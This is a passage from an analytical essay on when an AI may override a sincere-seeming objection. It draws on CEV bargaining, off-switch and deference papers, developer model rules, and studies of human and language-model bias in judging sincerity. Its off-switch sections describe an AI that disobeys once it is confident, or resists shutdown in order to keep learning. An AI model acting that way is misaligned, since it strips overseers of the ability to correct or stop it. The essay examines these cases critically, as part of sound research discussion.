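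Harsanyi also gave no weight to sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when these preferences would survive this correction. Robert Goodin defended a similar policy in *Laundering Preferences* (1986), arguing that a society may screen out some preferences before it adds them up, as well as using rights to block bad results afterwards. He pointed out that people do some of this screening themselves when they have to defend their claims in public. But someone who removes another person's malicious preference is judging that it shouldn't count, even though that person still has it.

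Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticize the idea of true preferences in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that economists who try to correct people's errors picture each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, whose consistent preferences should appear once the faults are removed. But psychology gives no reason to think that such an agent exists. For example, a diner might choose cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Someone with perfect attention and logic might still feel more drawn to whatever was in front, so the diner's inconsistency need not come from a mistake in reasoning.

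The tenth household might be in the same position. It would accept 27 at a meeting in the town hall but refuse any sum while standing on the riverbank. Neither answer has to be a mistake. If the AI calls the town-hall answer the true one, it is choosing between two sincere answers and presenting that choice as something it discovered.

Harsanyi's supporters can reply that nobody needs a complete set of true preferences to know that the friend doesn't want poison. That seems right, and it supports correcting the family's belief about the well. But the reply gives the AI much less support when it predicts that the family will stop grieving or lose its beliefs, because the AI then has to decide which version of the family should speak for the others. If the household may use its veto for any reason, the AI doesn't need to decide this.

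### What everyone would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition applies Harsanyi's idea to all of humanity. It holds that a very advanced AI should act on people's extrapolated wishes where these agree. Extrapolation is meant to let people escape errors they can't yet see. Arbital suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built a very advanced AI and given it their own values, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. People today may be making mistakes just as large.

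Under the proposal, the AI should also replace itself with something people would prefer, or shut down, if their extrapolated wishes were that no machine should act on those wishes. But the AI would have to work out that they wanted this, so the safeguard relies on the same predictions as the rest of the proposal.

A later version uses a parliament, a procedure the philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In the version for humanity, each person has a delegate who represents their extrapolated wishes. The delegates bargain on the assumption that chance will settle any vote, which gives each a small chance of dictating what the AI does if they fail to agree. This gives weight to how strongly people care. For example, people who care greatly about animals could use most of their influence to prevent cruelty that few others would insist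 on.

Cederborg noticed that the procedure also gives power to people who want others to suffer. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he describes Bill, who thinks everyone else deserves to suffer. The other delegates will make concessions to keep Bill from voting for that outcome, and they will concede more the worse the harm he wants.

Yudkowsky accepted this objection in his 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose that 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If bargaining fails, everyone else faces a 99% chance of heaven, worth 1, and a 1% chance of hell, worth −100:

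0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 99% would rather hand over the whole future than take the gamble. Yudkowsky called the problem "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start negotiations from a random dictator.

A sincerity filter wouldn't help. Someone who only pretended to want hell would gain nothing anyway, because their delegate would represent what they really wanted. The people Yudkowsky worries about sincerely want it, so they would pass even a perfect lie detector and be the only people able to gain from the threat.

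A critic who commented on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* thought the danger unlikely to matter in practice. The critic argued that fanatics are rare and that AI-designed minds might be able to enjoy life as intensely as they could suffer. If the second point were right, so that hell was only as bad as heaven is good, the gamble would be worth 0.98 and the 1% could demand very little. But rarity alone is not enough protection, since the fanatics in Yudkowsky's example are only one person in a hundred.

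The same critic asked why designers shouldn't just exclude fanatics, while admitting that people might fight over whom to exclude. Cederborg replied that the parliament would still favour whoever in the remaining group most wanted to hurt others.

### Bob's veto

One attempted fix lets the delegates choose only Pareto improvements over a world without a superintelligent AI, to stop anyone from demanding that the AI hurt others. Cederborg objected that no such improvements exist, which led to a long argument with a critic about a hypothetical man called Bob.

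Bob believes that any sufficiently powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics. He considers an AI that doesn't do so unethical, and would rather have no such AI than let an unethical one decide humanity's fate. Dave is a heretic who strongly objects to being punished. Punishing Dave makes things worse for him, and sparing him makes things worse for Bob, so one such pair among billions of people is enough to block everything.

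The critic first tried to get the fanatic to agree by compensating him. If twenty new cakes are divided among nine heretics and one fanatic, the fanatic can have eleven and each heretic can have one. If he minds each heretic's cake as much as he enjoys one of his own, he comes out two cakes ahead. This works with a strategic holdout and with a sincere fanatic who would accept enough cakes in compensation, but Bob wouldn't accept any number.

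Next, the critic questioned whether Bob's objection would survive extrapolation, because heretics already go unpunished in the world without the AI and Bob tolerates ordinary trade that benefits them. Heresy might also mean nothing to people who knew the truth about the universe. But the critic saw only a 20% chance that Bob's beliefs would not survive.

Cederborg answered that Bob's position is a value, not a belief, so new facts needn't change it. For the repair to work, extrapolation would have to change Bob and everyone like him. He thought a method that could do this would have to rewrite Bob's whole moral outlook in a way Bob would find horrifying.

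The critic eventually agreed that Bob's objection leaves no Pareto improvements when the baseline is a world without the AI. The critic suggested that it might help to use a baseline in which the AI exists but does nothing, because Bob couldn't then complain that the AI existed. Cederborg replied with a second Bob, who thinks an AI that never acts isn't in charge of anything, and so objects as soon as it does something. The critic found this Bob less convincing. Ignoring wishes for other people to suffer wouldn't satisfy either Bob, because both object to an unethical AI being in charge.

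Cederborg makes the stronger argument about whether extrapolation must change Bob. If Bob's view rests on a mistake about the universe, somebody can explain the mistake and see whether he changes his mind. If he understands and still objects, there is little reason to believe that his better self would agree. Whoever designs the extrapolation has a strong motive to conclude that he would, because that result allows the AI to act.

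But the designers can protect Dave without Bob's imaginary consent by deciding that Bob has no veto over whether Dave is punished, because it is Dave's life. This is close to Cederborg's suggestion for preferences about other people, and it leaves Bob's values as they are. Bob would lose his veto because of a public rule about what vetoes cover, which he could argue against in a way he couldn't argue against a prediction about who he would become.

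### Why a confident AI stops listening

The more certain an AI is that it knows what people want, the less it gains from asking them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows this with a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person stop it. If the person reliably stops bad actions and allows good ones, the robot never does worse by waiting for permission. But the benefit of waiting depends on the robot being uncertain and on the person choosing well. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

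Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds the possibility that people's answers are misleading. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. If it asks, it must follow her answer, and if she says no, the result is worth 0. The AI considers every value in a certain range equally likely:

| Possible value of the booking to Alice | Average value of booking without asking | Average value of asking, if her answers are reliable | Share of misleading answers at which asking stops being worthwhile |
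|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | About 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | About 1.2% |

Neth calculates the 1.2%, and the same method gives 31% for the less confident AI. When the AI is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, asking gains only 0.5, because it prevents few mistakes and those are mild. If *e* is the chance that her answer is misleading, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, which falls below 40, the value of not asking, once *e* passes 1.2%.

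Neth's reasons for expecting misleading answers include lies, strategic behaviour and self-deception. In this calculation, Alice's "no" is therefore less useful to the AI whether it suspects that she is bluffing or that she doesn't know what she wants.

If the AI may listen to Alice and then do as it likes, listening never makes it worse off in this example. But Alice's answer is then only advice, and if there is a 2% chance that her answer is misleading, the confident AI would book the hotel whatever she said.

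The same thing can happen in the valley. Suppose every household with a grave loss refuses, and one in ten of those with a modest loss refuses as a bluff. An AI that starts out 80% sure that the tenth household's loss is modest will be only 29% sure after hearing "no", and should leave the river alone. An AI that starts out 99% sure will still be 91% sure after the same refusal, well above the 61% at which diverting the river does more good than harm on average.

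That confidence may be justified. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) make the best case for an AI that sometimes disobeys. They prove that when people make mistakes, a robot that correctly infers their preferences from their orders does better on average than one that obeys every order. In their simulations, the robot becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows an order only when the order is the best one.

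Their proof assumes that the robot's model of people is right. If the model leaves out something people care about, the robot disobeys more than it should. It will never follow an order that no version of its model can explain. Suppose the AI's model of the household includes water, crops and money, but not graves. Perhaps no combination of these explains why the family turns down 27, so the AI concludes that the family is bluffing or confused. Milli and colleagues found that including irrelevant features makes a robot more obedient, and they recommend erring on that side.

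The person saying "no" may also be trying to stop the AI itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that thinks any of three sets of values could be the right one. When it starts to act on one set and sees its programmers try to shut it down, it takes this as a sign that it chose the wrong set, so it might let them. But it seems to have a better option, which is to avoid being shut down, study people until it has learned all it can, and then act on the result. By then it would have no reason to defer to anyone. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being shut down now.

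*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a humorous example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so no amount of learning will make it reconsider the paperclips.

Defenders of this approach reply that the problem is what the AI was able to learn. They say that if the right values are among those it considers possible, it will eventually find them, and its refusal to shut down might then be right. Arbital largely accepts this, but says that as of 2017 nobody had proposed a starting point that would reliably lead to the right values. The disagreement is therefore about whether people could know that the starting point was good enough before the AI stopped listening to them. This matters because people most need an off switch when the AI is confident and wrong, and its confidence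 gives this kind of AI less reason to obey the switch.

Keeping the AI uncertain only partly solves the problem. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty tends to shrink as the AI learns, and an AI good enough to judge whether objections are sincere will have learned a lot about people.

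### What developers tell their models

Another solution is to make deference a rule that holds however confident the AI becomes. Anthropic takes this approach in its constitution for Claude, which asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, whether or not Claude doubts its own judgement. Claude may object openly, but it shouldn't resist when the appropriate people tell it to stop. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for its models, similarly forbids them to adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own.

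For everyday requests, both companies want their models to look a little beyond people's literal words. Under the constitution, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and should avoid assuming too much about what users "really" want. If somebody wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy over protecting them. Under the *Model Spec*, models should address what users imply as well as what they say, without overstepping. Correcting the family's mistake about its well would fit these rules, but deciding that the family will get over its grief probably wouldn't.

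The constitution does use extrapolated wishes in one place, where the test of whether a user's reliance on Claude is healthy is whether the user would endorse it on reflection. If Claude gets this wrong, it might encourage someone to learn a skill they would rather leave to Claude. That person can still refuse, unlike a family whose riverbank is already under water.

These rules also protect users much more than bystanders. If the nine neighbours used Claude to negotiate for them, the tenth household would be the other party. Under the constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate towards that household but not represent its interests. The household would have a veto only if the valley's own rules provided one, because the constitution does not.

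## Why people with unusual values are disbelieved most

Suppose the valley's rules do give the tenth household a veto, and the AI may set a refusal aside only when it thinks the household is bluffing. Suppose also that the AI is perfectly calibrated, so that when it puts the chance of a bluff at 83%, the household is bluffing 83% of the time. The AI can still disbelieve every sincere household with an unusual value while believing every household with common values.

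### One household in a hundred

Imagine 10,000 households in valleys like this one. One in 100 believes that the dead must lie undisturbed and would find it intolerable to have a river moved across its family's graves. Of the other 9,900 households, 5% would falsely claim this belief to get a larger payment. The AI hears from 100 sincere households and 495 pretenders, so only about 17% of the claims are sincere.

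If the AI has no other evidence and follows the odds, it disbelieves all 595 households. It is right about 83% of them, and the other 17% are sincere households that it wrongly disbelieves.

More generally, if a share *r* of people hold a value and a share *f* of the rest would feign it, a claim to hold it is true with probability *r* / (*r* + *f*(1 − *r*)). With *f* at 5%, the results change abruptly as the value becomes more common:

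| Share of people who hold the value | Chance that a claim to hold it is true | Sincere holders disbelieved by an AI that follows the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | All |
| 3% | 38% | All |
| 5% | 51% | None |
| 20% | 83% | None |
| 40% | 93% | None |

A lie detector offers limited help. If it classifies 74% of each group correctly, 74 sincere households pass, but so do 129 pretenders, so a household that passes still has only a 37% chance of being sincere. If the pretenders would lose 20 and the sincere households 200, the AI would override even the households that passed, because there is a 63% chance that the loss is only 20, and the AI diverts the river when that chance exceeds 61%.

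The 5% is an assumption. If 0.5% of people without the belief would feign it, a claim to hold it would be true 67% of the time. Few people may feign a rare belief because few know enough about it. But a rare belief also suits a bluffer, since it is hard to check and explains why no ordinary payment would be enough.

The result also depends on which households the AI compares the family with. Suppose the family belongs to a small congregation in which half the households hold the belief and 5% of the rest would feign it, so that 95% of claims made there are true. An AI that knows only the figures for all 10,000 households is calibrated if it gives the family's claim a 17% chance of being true, while one that knows about the congregation is calibrated at 95%. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that the AI has looked closely enough at the particular family.

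### When an honest manner looks dishonest

Having unusual values puts sincere people at a disadvantage even if the AI reads every cue correctly. Some cues are also more misleading for some groups than for others.

Lim, Young and Brewer (2021), in *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, filmed interviews with 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults about an envelope said to contain $20. None had taken the money, and all said so. Each of 1,410 online observers watched one video and rated either the person's truthfulness or their general credibility. On a suspicion scale from 2 to 12, the autistic adults scored an average of 0.86 points higher than the non-autistic adults.

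Observers didn't seem to know what had made them suspicious. About 28% of those who rated truthfulness mentioned that the person looked away, but when the researchers measured this behaviour, it didn't predict the ratings. None of the five autistic traits they studied explained the gap, so coaching someone to make eye contact might not help.

The two groups also differed in that the non-autistic adults were all university students and more of them were women. Still, the autistic adults weren't lying in these interviews, and *Autistic adults’ inclination to lie in everyday situations* found no significant difference in how inclined autistic and non-autistic adults said they were to lie. Lim and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which mock jurors found autistic witnesses just as credible as others. Those witnesses described a first aid incident and had no obvious reason to lie.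 A household that stands to gain 89 by objecting has such a reason, so it is more like the people suspected of theft.

Bias doesn't always lead people to disbelieve a group more often. Lloyd, Hugenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Black and White Lies*, showed people videos of Black and White speakers telling truths and lies about their relationships. White participants judged the Black speakers truthful more often than the White ones. But eye tracking showed that they looked at the "lie" button sooner when the speaker was Black, which suggests that they were suspicious at first and then overcorrected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *White People Show Race Bias When Judging Deception*, Lloyd warns that people may be unable to make this correction when tired or rushed.

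Zanette, Hagi Hussein and Malloy (2023), in *Adult’s veracity judgments of Black and White children’s statements*, found a similar pattern using written stories about a seven-year-old who denies cheating or damaging a laptop. White adults thought the child was lying 51% of the time when a photograph showed a White child and 36% when it showed a Black child. Among Black adults, the figures were 56% and 35%. These results show that people can judge the same denial differently depending on who makes it, but they don't support the claim that people always believe minorities less.

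### Language models and dialect

An AI can notice the dialect of a written objection. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English. In one test, the text was the only evidence in an imaginary criminal trial. The models convicted 68.7% of the defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard American English. When the researchers said that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard American English.

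Training on human feedback made what the models said about African Americans more positive, but it didn't clearly change how they judged the dialect.

The problem persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on pairs of texts with the same content. On average, the models were 77 percentage points less likely to call a text professional when it was in African American English, and 15 points more likely to say it expressed anger. Yet when only the name in a text changed, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more employable than those with White names. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. If so, an AI could pass a fairness test based on names and still distrust a household because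 of its members' grammar.

Judgements of a writer's professionalism or anger could easily affect judgements of their sincerity, but they aren't the same thing. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing sincerity by asking three small models whether they would trust a writer with an important task. Llama 3.2 trusted the writers of 11 out of 15 standard English texts, but only 7 of the 15 versions in African American English. When the researchers told it to reason step by step about whether it was judging how people spoke rather than what they said, it trusted 14 of the standard English writers and only 2 of the others. Having the model's answers criticised and revised reduced bias overall, although another language model did the scoring. The experiment used only 15 pairs of sentences,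 so it mainly shows that telling a model to watch for this bias can increase it.

Other dialects attract different suspicions. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked ten models to assess possible tenants and found that Nigerian Pidgin made the word "corrupt" about 68% more likely than standard American English did. In the same test, the models responded more favourably to formal Nigerian English than to standard American English, so they weren't simply reacting to nationality. The average effects were small, only modestly larger than those of changing a trivial detail such as a person's favourite colour.

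Disclosure may not help either. When Lim and colleagues told observers to suppose that the person in the video was autistic, the gap in suspicion fell from 0.86 to 0.20 points and was no longer statistically significant. But *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that models showed more bias when told that somebody wrote in a dialect than when they saw the dialect itself. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) also found that labels made bias worse, as did comparing texts side by side. An AI that reads ten households' objections together might therefore be less fair than one that reads each alone.

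### Being believed less because of who you are

The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer's prejudice makes them give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. If an AI distrusts a family's account of its graves because the family writes in Pidgin, it commits testimonial injustice, or at least reproduces other people's.

The calibrated AI is a harder case. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) explains that someone suffers a credibility deficit when a hearer gives her less credibility than the evidence supports. If the AI's evidence supports only a 17% chance that the family is sincere, the family suffers no deficit by this standard, and the AI need not be prejudiced. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) proposes indices for measuring such deficits in algorithms. An index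 that used the evidence as its standard could show a deficit for the AI that distrusts Pidgin, but it would show none for the calibrated AI.

The sincere family still has a complaint, because it told the truth and the AI dismissed its objection based on how often other people lie. The family will face the same odds of being disbelieved the next time somebody proposes a road or a reservoir. Because these mistakes aren't random, they fall on the same families each time instead of being spread across households. The AI may not be to blame for its estimate, but a rule whose mistakes always harm the same people needs further justification.

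### Holdouts who pose as a minority

Defenders of discounting can point out that believing everyone also harms people. If the AI believes all 595 households, it saves the valleys 11,000 by protecting the 100 sincere ones, but it forgoes 34,650 because of the 495 pretenders. Where the river would have brought clean water to poor families, those families bear much of that loss.

People who fake unusual values may also be rich. A landowner who wants to keep a water pipe off his estate can announce that a grove on the route is sacred to him. A company can pay for an association to defend the grove, publish a newsletter and hold an annual ceremony. If the AI never questions anyone who claims to belong to a vulnerable minority, the most powerful objectors have a reason to make that claim.

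This is a good argument against giving every objector an unlimited veto, but a weaker one for letting the AI judge sincerity. The landowner can hire someone to write a moving objection in standard English and supply years of documents to support it. The family with the graves may have only its word. An AI judging sincerity could therefore dismiss the family and believe the landowner.

### A higher bar for rare values

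One remedy is to demand more certainty before discounting a rare value. Suppose the AI uses the detector that correctly classifies 74% of each group, but overrides a household's veto only if it is at least 90% sure that the household is bluffing. The detector flags 366 bluffing households and 26 sincere ones, so a flagged household is 93% likely to be bluffing. The flagged households therefore lose their vetoes, and the rest keep theirs.

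This spares 74 of the 100 sincere households, which saves 8,140, but it also spares the 129 pretenders who pass, which loses about 9,010. Compared with overriding all 595 objections, the valleys lose a surprisingly small amount, about 870 in total or 1.5 per objection.

These numbers assume that the detector is not biased against the minority and that the bar is 90%. If the detector flags 60% of sincere holders because of their dialect, and the AI doesn't know this, the AI will override 60 of them instead of 26. If the bar is 95%, the AI will override nobody, so every pretender will succeed.

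Bluffers could also exploit the higher bar by claiming the rarest value they can think of. Almost any value is rare if someone describes it precisely enough. Love of rivers is common, for example, but perhaps only one person loves a particular bend at dusk. Someone has to decide how broadly to group values, and that person can then choose which objectors get the extra protection.

### Asking the community

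The AI could instead ask people who share the value whether the household really holds it. Suppose the congregation would vouch for 90% of sincere holders and 10% of pretenders. Its vouching for a household would then raise the chance that the claim is true from 17% to about 65%. Elders might know that the household has tended the graves for decades, which the AI couldn't learn from the household's letter.

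But the congregation could refuse to vouch for a member who had quarrelled with its leaders, or demand money or obedience in return. It might vouch for a bluffer for a share of the payment. The landowner's association would certainly vouch for him. Courts that test religious sincerity must similarly avoid treating a believer's disagreement with her own church as proof that she is lying.

Some sincere people have no community that can vouch for them. The family that scattered a child's ashes on the riverbank may belong to no religion and have told nobody. If the AI treats a lack of corroboration as evidence of bluffing, it will penalise the most private and unusual attachments. It should therefore let corroboration help an objector but give little weight to its absence.

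### Interests on which sincerity doesn't matter

The third remedy is to list protected interests, such as a person's body, home, place of worship or family graves, and never question the sincerity of an objection that concerns them. The AI would ask only whether the action affects a listed interest. The woman who refused the medical trial would keep her veto because the trial concerned her body. In the valley, the AI would check whether the new channel crosses a grave, without asking how deeply the family grieves. It wouldn't have to interpret anyone's dialect or manner, and most of the 495 pretenders would probably have no grave to point to.

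People could create the facts they need. Once a pipeline looks likely, a landowner could bury a relative on its route or turn a barn into a chapel. The rule could protect only interests that existed before anyone proposed the project, but then it would not protect a family whose child died afterwards. It could also let the household stop the project but not sell its consent. That would keep a bluffer from getting the 89 he hoped for, without hurting a family that would refuse any sum. But a landowner who simply wants no pipe on his estate would still benefit, and a family willing to accept generous compensation could no longer get it.

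Protected interests can also conflict. If a grave lies on the only route for a village's drinking water, the list must rank the two interests, because otherwise it gives one family control over the others' health. Powerful people might also get the view from an estate added to the list and a custom they find strange left out. A short list of serious interests, open to challenge by the people it leaves out, would be harder for them to manipulate. But it would still miss values that nobody had thought to include, and the people who hold those values would need the higher bar.

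## How people respond once they know objections may be discounted

The calculations so far treat bluffers as a fixed share of the people who object. But households that know the AI may discount their objections will change what they say, and some will stop saying anything. The AI's estimates of how often people bluff and what a bluff looks like will then be out of date.

### Better detection can lead to more lying

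Economists study this problem with models in which a sender knows the truth and a listener must act on what the sender says. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) adds a detector that flags some lies and never flags a true statement. The sender first commits to a rate of lying, which the listener knows. She wants the listener to make the same decision whatever the truth is, and the only consequence of being caught is that the listener learns the truth.

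In a hypothetical case, an association writes objections for 1,000 households, each facing its own river diversion. Diversion would mean a loss of 200 for each of 250 households and 20 for each of the other 750. The association wants the AI to accept as many objections as possible. The AI leaves a river alone if there is at least a 39% chance that the loss is grave. This is equivalent to the 61% bar, which applies to the chance that the loss is minor.

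With no detector, the association can claim a grave loss for all 250 grave households and for 393 modest ones. The AI accepts all 643 claims, because just enough of them are true. By Min and Ederer's formula, the association responds to a detector like this:

| Share of bluffs the detector catches | Bluffs the association sends | Bluffs caught | Bluffs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 393 | 0 | 393 |
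| 20% | 491 | 98 | 393 |
| 40% | 655 | 262 | 393 |
| 48% | 750 | 357 | 393 |

The AI catches hundreds of bluffs, but the valleys still gain 25,000 in every row, the same as if it diverted every river without reading any objections. Once it catches more than about 48% of bluffs, the association has no more households with modest losses to bluff for, and better detection starts to help. If only 100 of the 1,000 households faced a grave loss, the detector would have to catch about 83% of bluffs before it helped.

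A detector with 74% accuracy would meet the first of those thresholds, but it would also flag 26% of true statements. Min and Ederer show that when a weak detector makes a few such mistakes, the listener still gains nothing and the sender does worse. They also find that detection becomes useless, however accurate, if senders can make vague statements that are never literally false, such as "This would hurt us badly."

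A single household can't commit itself to a rate of lying, so the model fits an association better. It might also fit a company whose AI writes objections for thousands of clients, because the company's record would show how often its letters exaggerate. Min and Ederer also consider senders who keep to their announced rate only some of the time. In one example, where senders keep to it a third of the time, the formulas imply that a listener does better with a detector that catches 20% of lies than with one that catches 40%. The 40% detector makes unflagged statements credible enough for the sender to exploit.

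### When detection keeps people honest

Detection looks more useful when senders make no commitment and say whatever suits them at the time. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, describe such a model, published in 2018 by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas. Every sender wants the listener to think their number is as high as possible, and a detector exposes each lie with a fixed probability. Senders with low numbers lie and claim very high ones. Those with middling or high numbers tell the truth, because if they were caught lying, the listener would assume their numbers were low.

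For households with losses between 0 and 200, the two dividing lines might fall at 40 and 150. Those who would lose less than 40 claim more than 150, and everyone else is honest. The listener learns more than it would if every claim were meaningless, but it can't separate the honest high claims from the lies. It therefore treats them all as a loss of 150, even when an honest family would lose 200.

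A household may also share some of the AI's aims, for example if it wants a fair settlement but leans towards its own side. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, shows that complete honesty is then possible even if the detector catches fewer than half of all lies. But improving the detector can make complete honesty impossible. If people must give precise figures, it is possible only at some intermediate detection rates or when detection is perfect.

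If people can be vague in Balbuzanov's model, complete honesty is possible whenever the rate at which lies are detected is high enough. Vagueness has the opposite effect in Min and Ederer's model, where the sender and listener have no interests in common. Whether the AI should accept "more than 50, and we would rather not say how much more" therefore depends on whether households see it as a partner or an opponent.

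### Objectors learn what the AI looks for

People can also change the evidence. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of a school that learns that pupils from homes with many books do well. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books. In the formal game, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and a player called Contestant then alters his features to satisfy it if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the expense or effort of the change.

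If people know that an AI trusts objections containing specific memories, they will soon send it many of them, sincere or not. A long, detailed letter used to take a family several evenings to write, which was weak evidence that they cared. A language model can now write one in seconds, so its length and detail are little evidence of that. The AI's best response is to rely on features that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested this approach on spam in a Brazilian social network, where a spammer could make a message look more innocent by removing its link to malware, but the message would then no longer serve its purpose.

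The AI could instead keep its criteria secret, but Hardt and colleagues argue that criteria leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who must estimate an unpublished rule from the examples they can see. In the valley, an association that has handled thousands of objections could estimate the rule quite well, while a family objecting for the first time would have to guess. Secrecy would therefore hinder the family most, and it would also make a wrong decision harder to contest.

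Letters written by AI create another problem in public consultations, where officials often have no list of everyone affected. Someone can submit 500 objections under invented names, which misrepresents who is objecting whether or not that person really opposes the plan. A household that signs its own name but claims it would lose 200 when it would lose 20 is misrepresenting its preference instead.

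An official can screen out invented objectors by checking that each one exists and lives nearby, without judging anyone's sincerity. This check would not expose the bluffing household. The official should not reject letters because they sound alike, since 50 real neighbours may have used the same program to express sincere objections. Inventing neighbours would not help anyone in the valley, where exactly ten households have a veto.

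### Paying to be believed

Relying on expensive evidence makes honest people pay for it too. Suppose a modest household can raise its payment from 27 to 89 by bluffing, so it would spend up to 62 on fake evidence. The AI could deter it by demanding proof that costs 65 to assemble, such as surveys, sworn statements and a documented history of the family's use of the riverbank. A household that would lose 200 would still find the proof worth paying for.

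In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define "social burden" as the average effort or expense that deserving people must bear to be accepted. They prove that this burden always rises when an institution makes its decisions more accurate by guarding against gaming. They argue that the right rule usually lies somewhere between maximum accuracy and no protection against gaming.

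Milli and colleagues find that the burden can also fall most heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap between groups widens as the institution becomes more accurate. Requiring proof that costs 65 would shut out a poor family that faced a grave loss but couldn't raise the money.

### Why sincere people exaggerate too

Once the AI discounts claims, it underestimates the losses of people who report them honestly. If it halves every claim and a household that would lose 50 claims 50, the AI counts a loss of only 25. The household has to claim 100 for the AI to count the full 50.

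Suppose most households want credit for twice what they would lose, and each year the AI adjusts for the previous year's exaggeration. For a household that would lose 50, the figures then run as follows:

| Year | The AI divides claims by | An exaggerator claims | A household wanting credit for 50 must claim | The true figure of 50 earns credit for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
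| 2 | 2 | 200 | 100 | 25 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 200 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 800 | 400 | 6.25 |

By the fourth year, a household that claims 400 is exaggerating eightfold but deceives nobody, because the AI correctly reads its claim as 50. A household that truthfully says 50 badly misleads the AI. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, build a model around this difference between saying something false and creating a false belief. The spiral most hurts newcomers who don't know how much others exaggerate and people whose conscience stops them from doing the same.

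People usually limit how much they exaggerate, because bigger lies are harder to tell or more dangerous. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) assumes that each further step away from the truth is harder or riskier than the last, so people inflate their claims, but only up to a point. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, the average exaggeration equals the listener's sensitivity to the claim divided by a number that measures how hard or risky lying is. If the sensitivity stays roughly the same, halving that number about doubles the average exaggeration.

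Heavy penalties for false figures would stop the spiral, but in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, higher penalties for literal untruth make messages less informative as well as less exaggerated. Some things are hard to describe in words or numbers, and an exaggeration can convey what a literal statement would miss. A family asked for the cost of losing the place where it scattered a child's ashes has no correct number to give. If it fears a penalty, it may report only what it can defend, such as the market value of the land.

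### Making the objection real

A household that expects the AI to detect bluffs can make its claims true instead. It might sign a contract to pay a cousin 100 if it ever accepts less than 80 for the river, or hand the riverbank to a trust whose deed forbids any sale. "We can't sign for less than 80" is then true, so a lie detector wouldn't flag it. The household that planted an orchard because caring would raise its price has gone further, since it really would lose 200.

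People who study threats often compare this with a boulder rolling towards a car. The driver swerves because the boulder won't respond to anything she does. If drivers always swerve for boulders, other people have a reason to make themselves just as unresponsive. One proposed answer is for drivers to swerve for natural boulders but never for one that somebody set rolling to make them swerve. If everyone knew drivers behaved this way, nobody would gain by setting a boulder rolling.

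An AI that discounts insincere objections would respect an orchard planted for its fruit and ignore one planted to block the diversion. But the two orchards may look identical, and the family may not be sure of its own motives. Diverting the river away from a loved orchard harms the valley by 110, while each later case in which the policy prevents such a preference from forming benefits it by at most 70. The AI would therefore have to deter at least two future orchards to make up for overriding one.

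The reasoning also works for both sides. The AI hopes that never yielding will discourage people from making themselves unable to drop an objection, while the household hopes to force the AI to yield by doing exactly that, whatever the AI's policy is. If both commit, the river moves, the family loses 200 and the contract or the orchard was for nothing. An AI could limit the damage by announcing, before anyone has bound themselves, that it will disregard contracts made after a certain date. That works fairly well for contracts, but not for grief or attachment, which the AI can't ask people to stop feeling.

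### Silence and low offers

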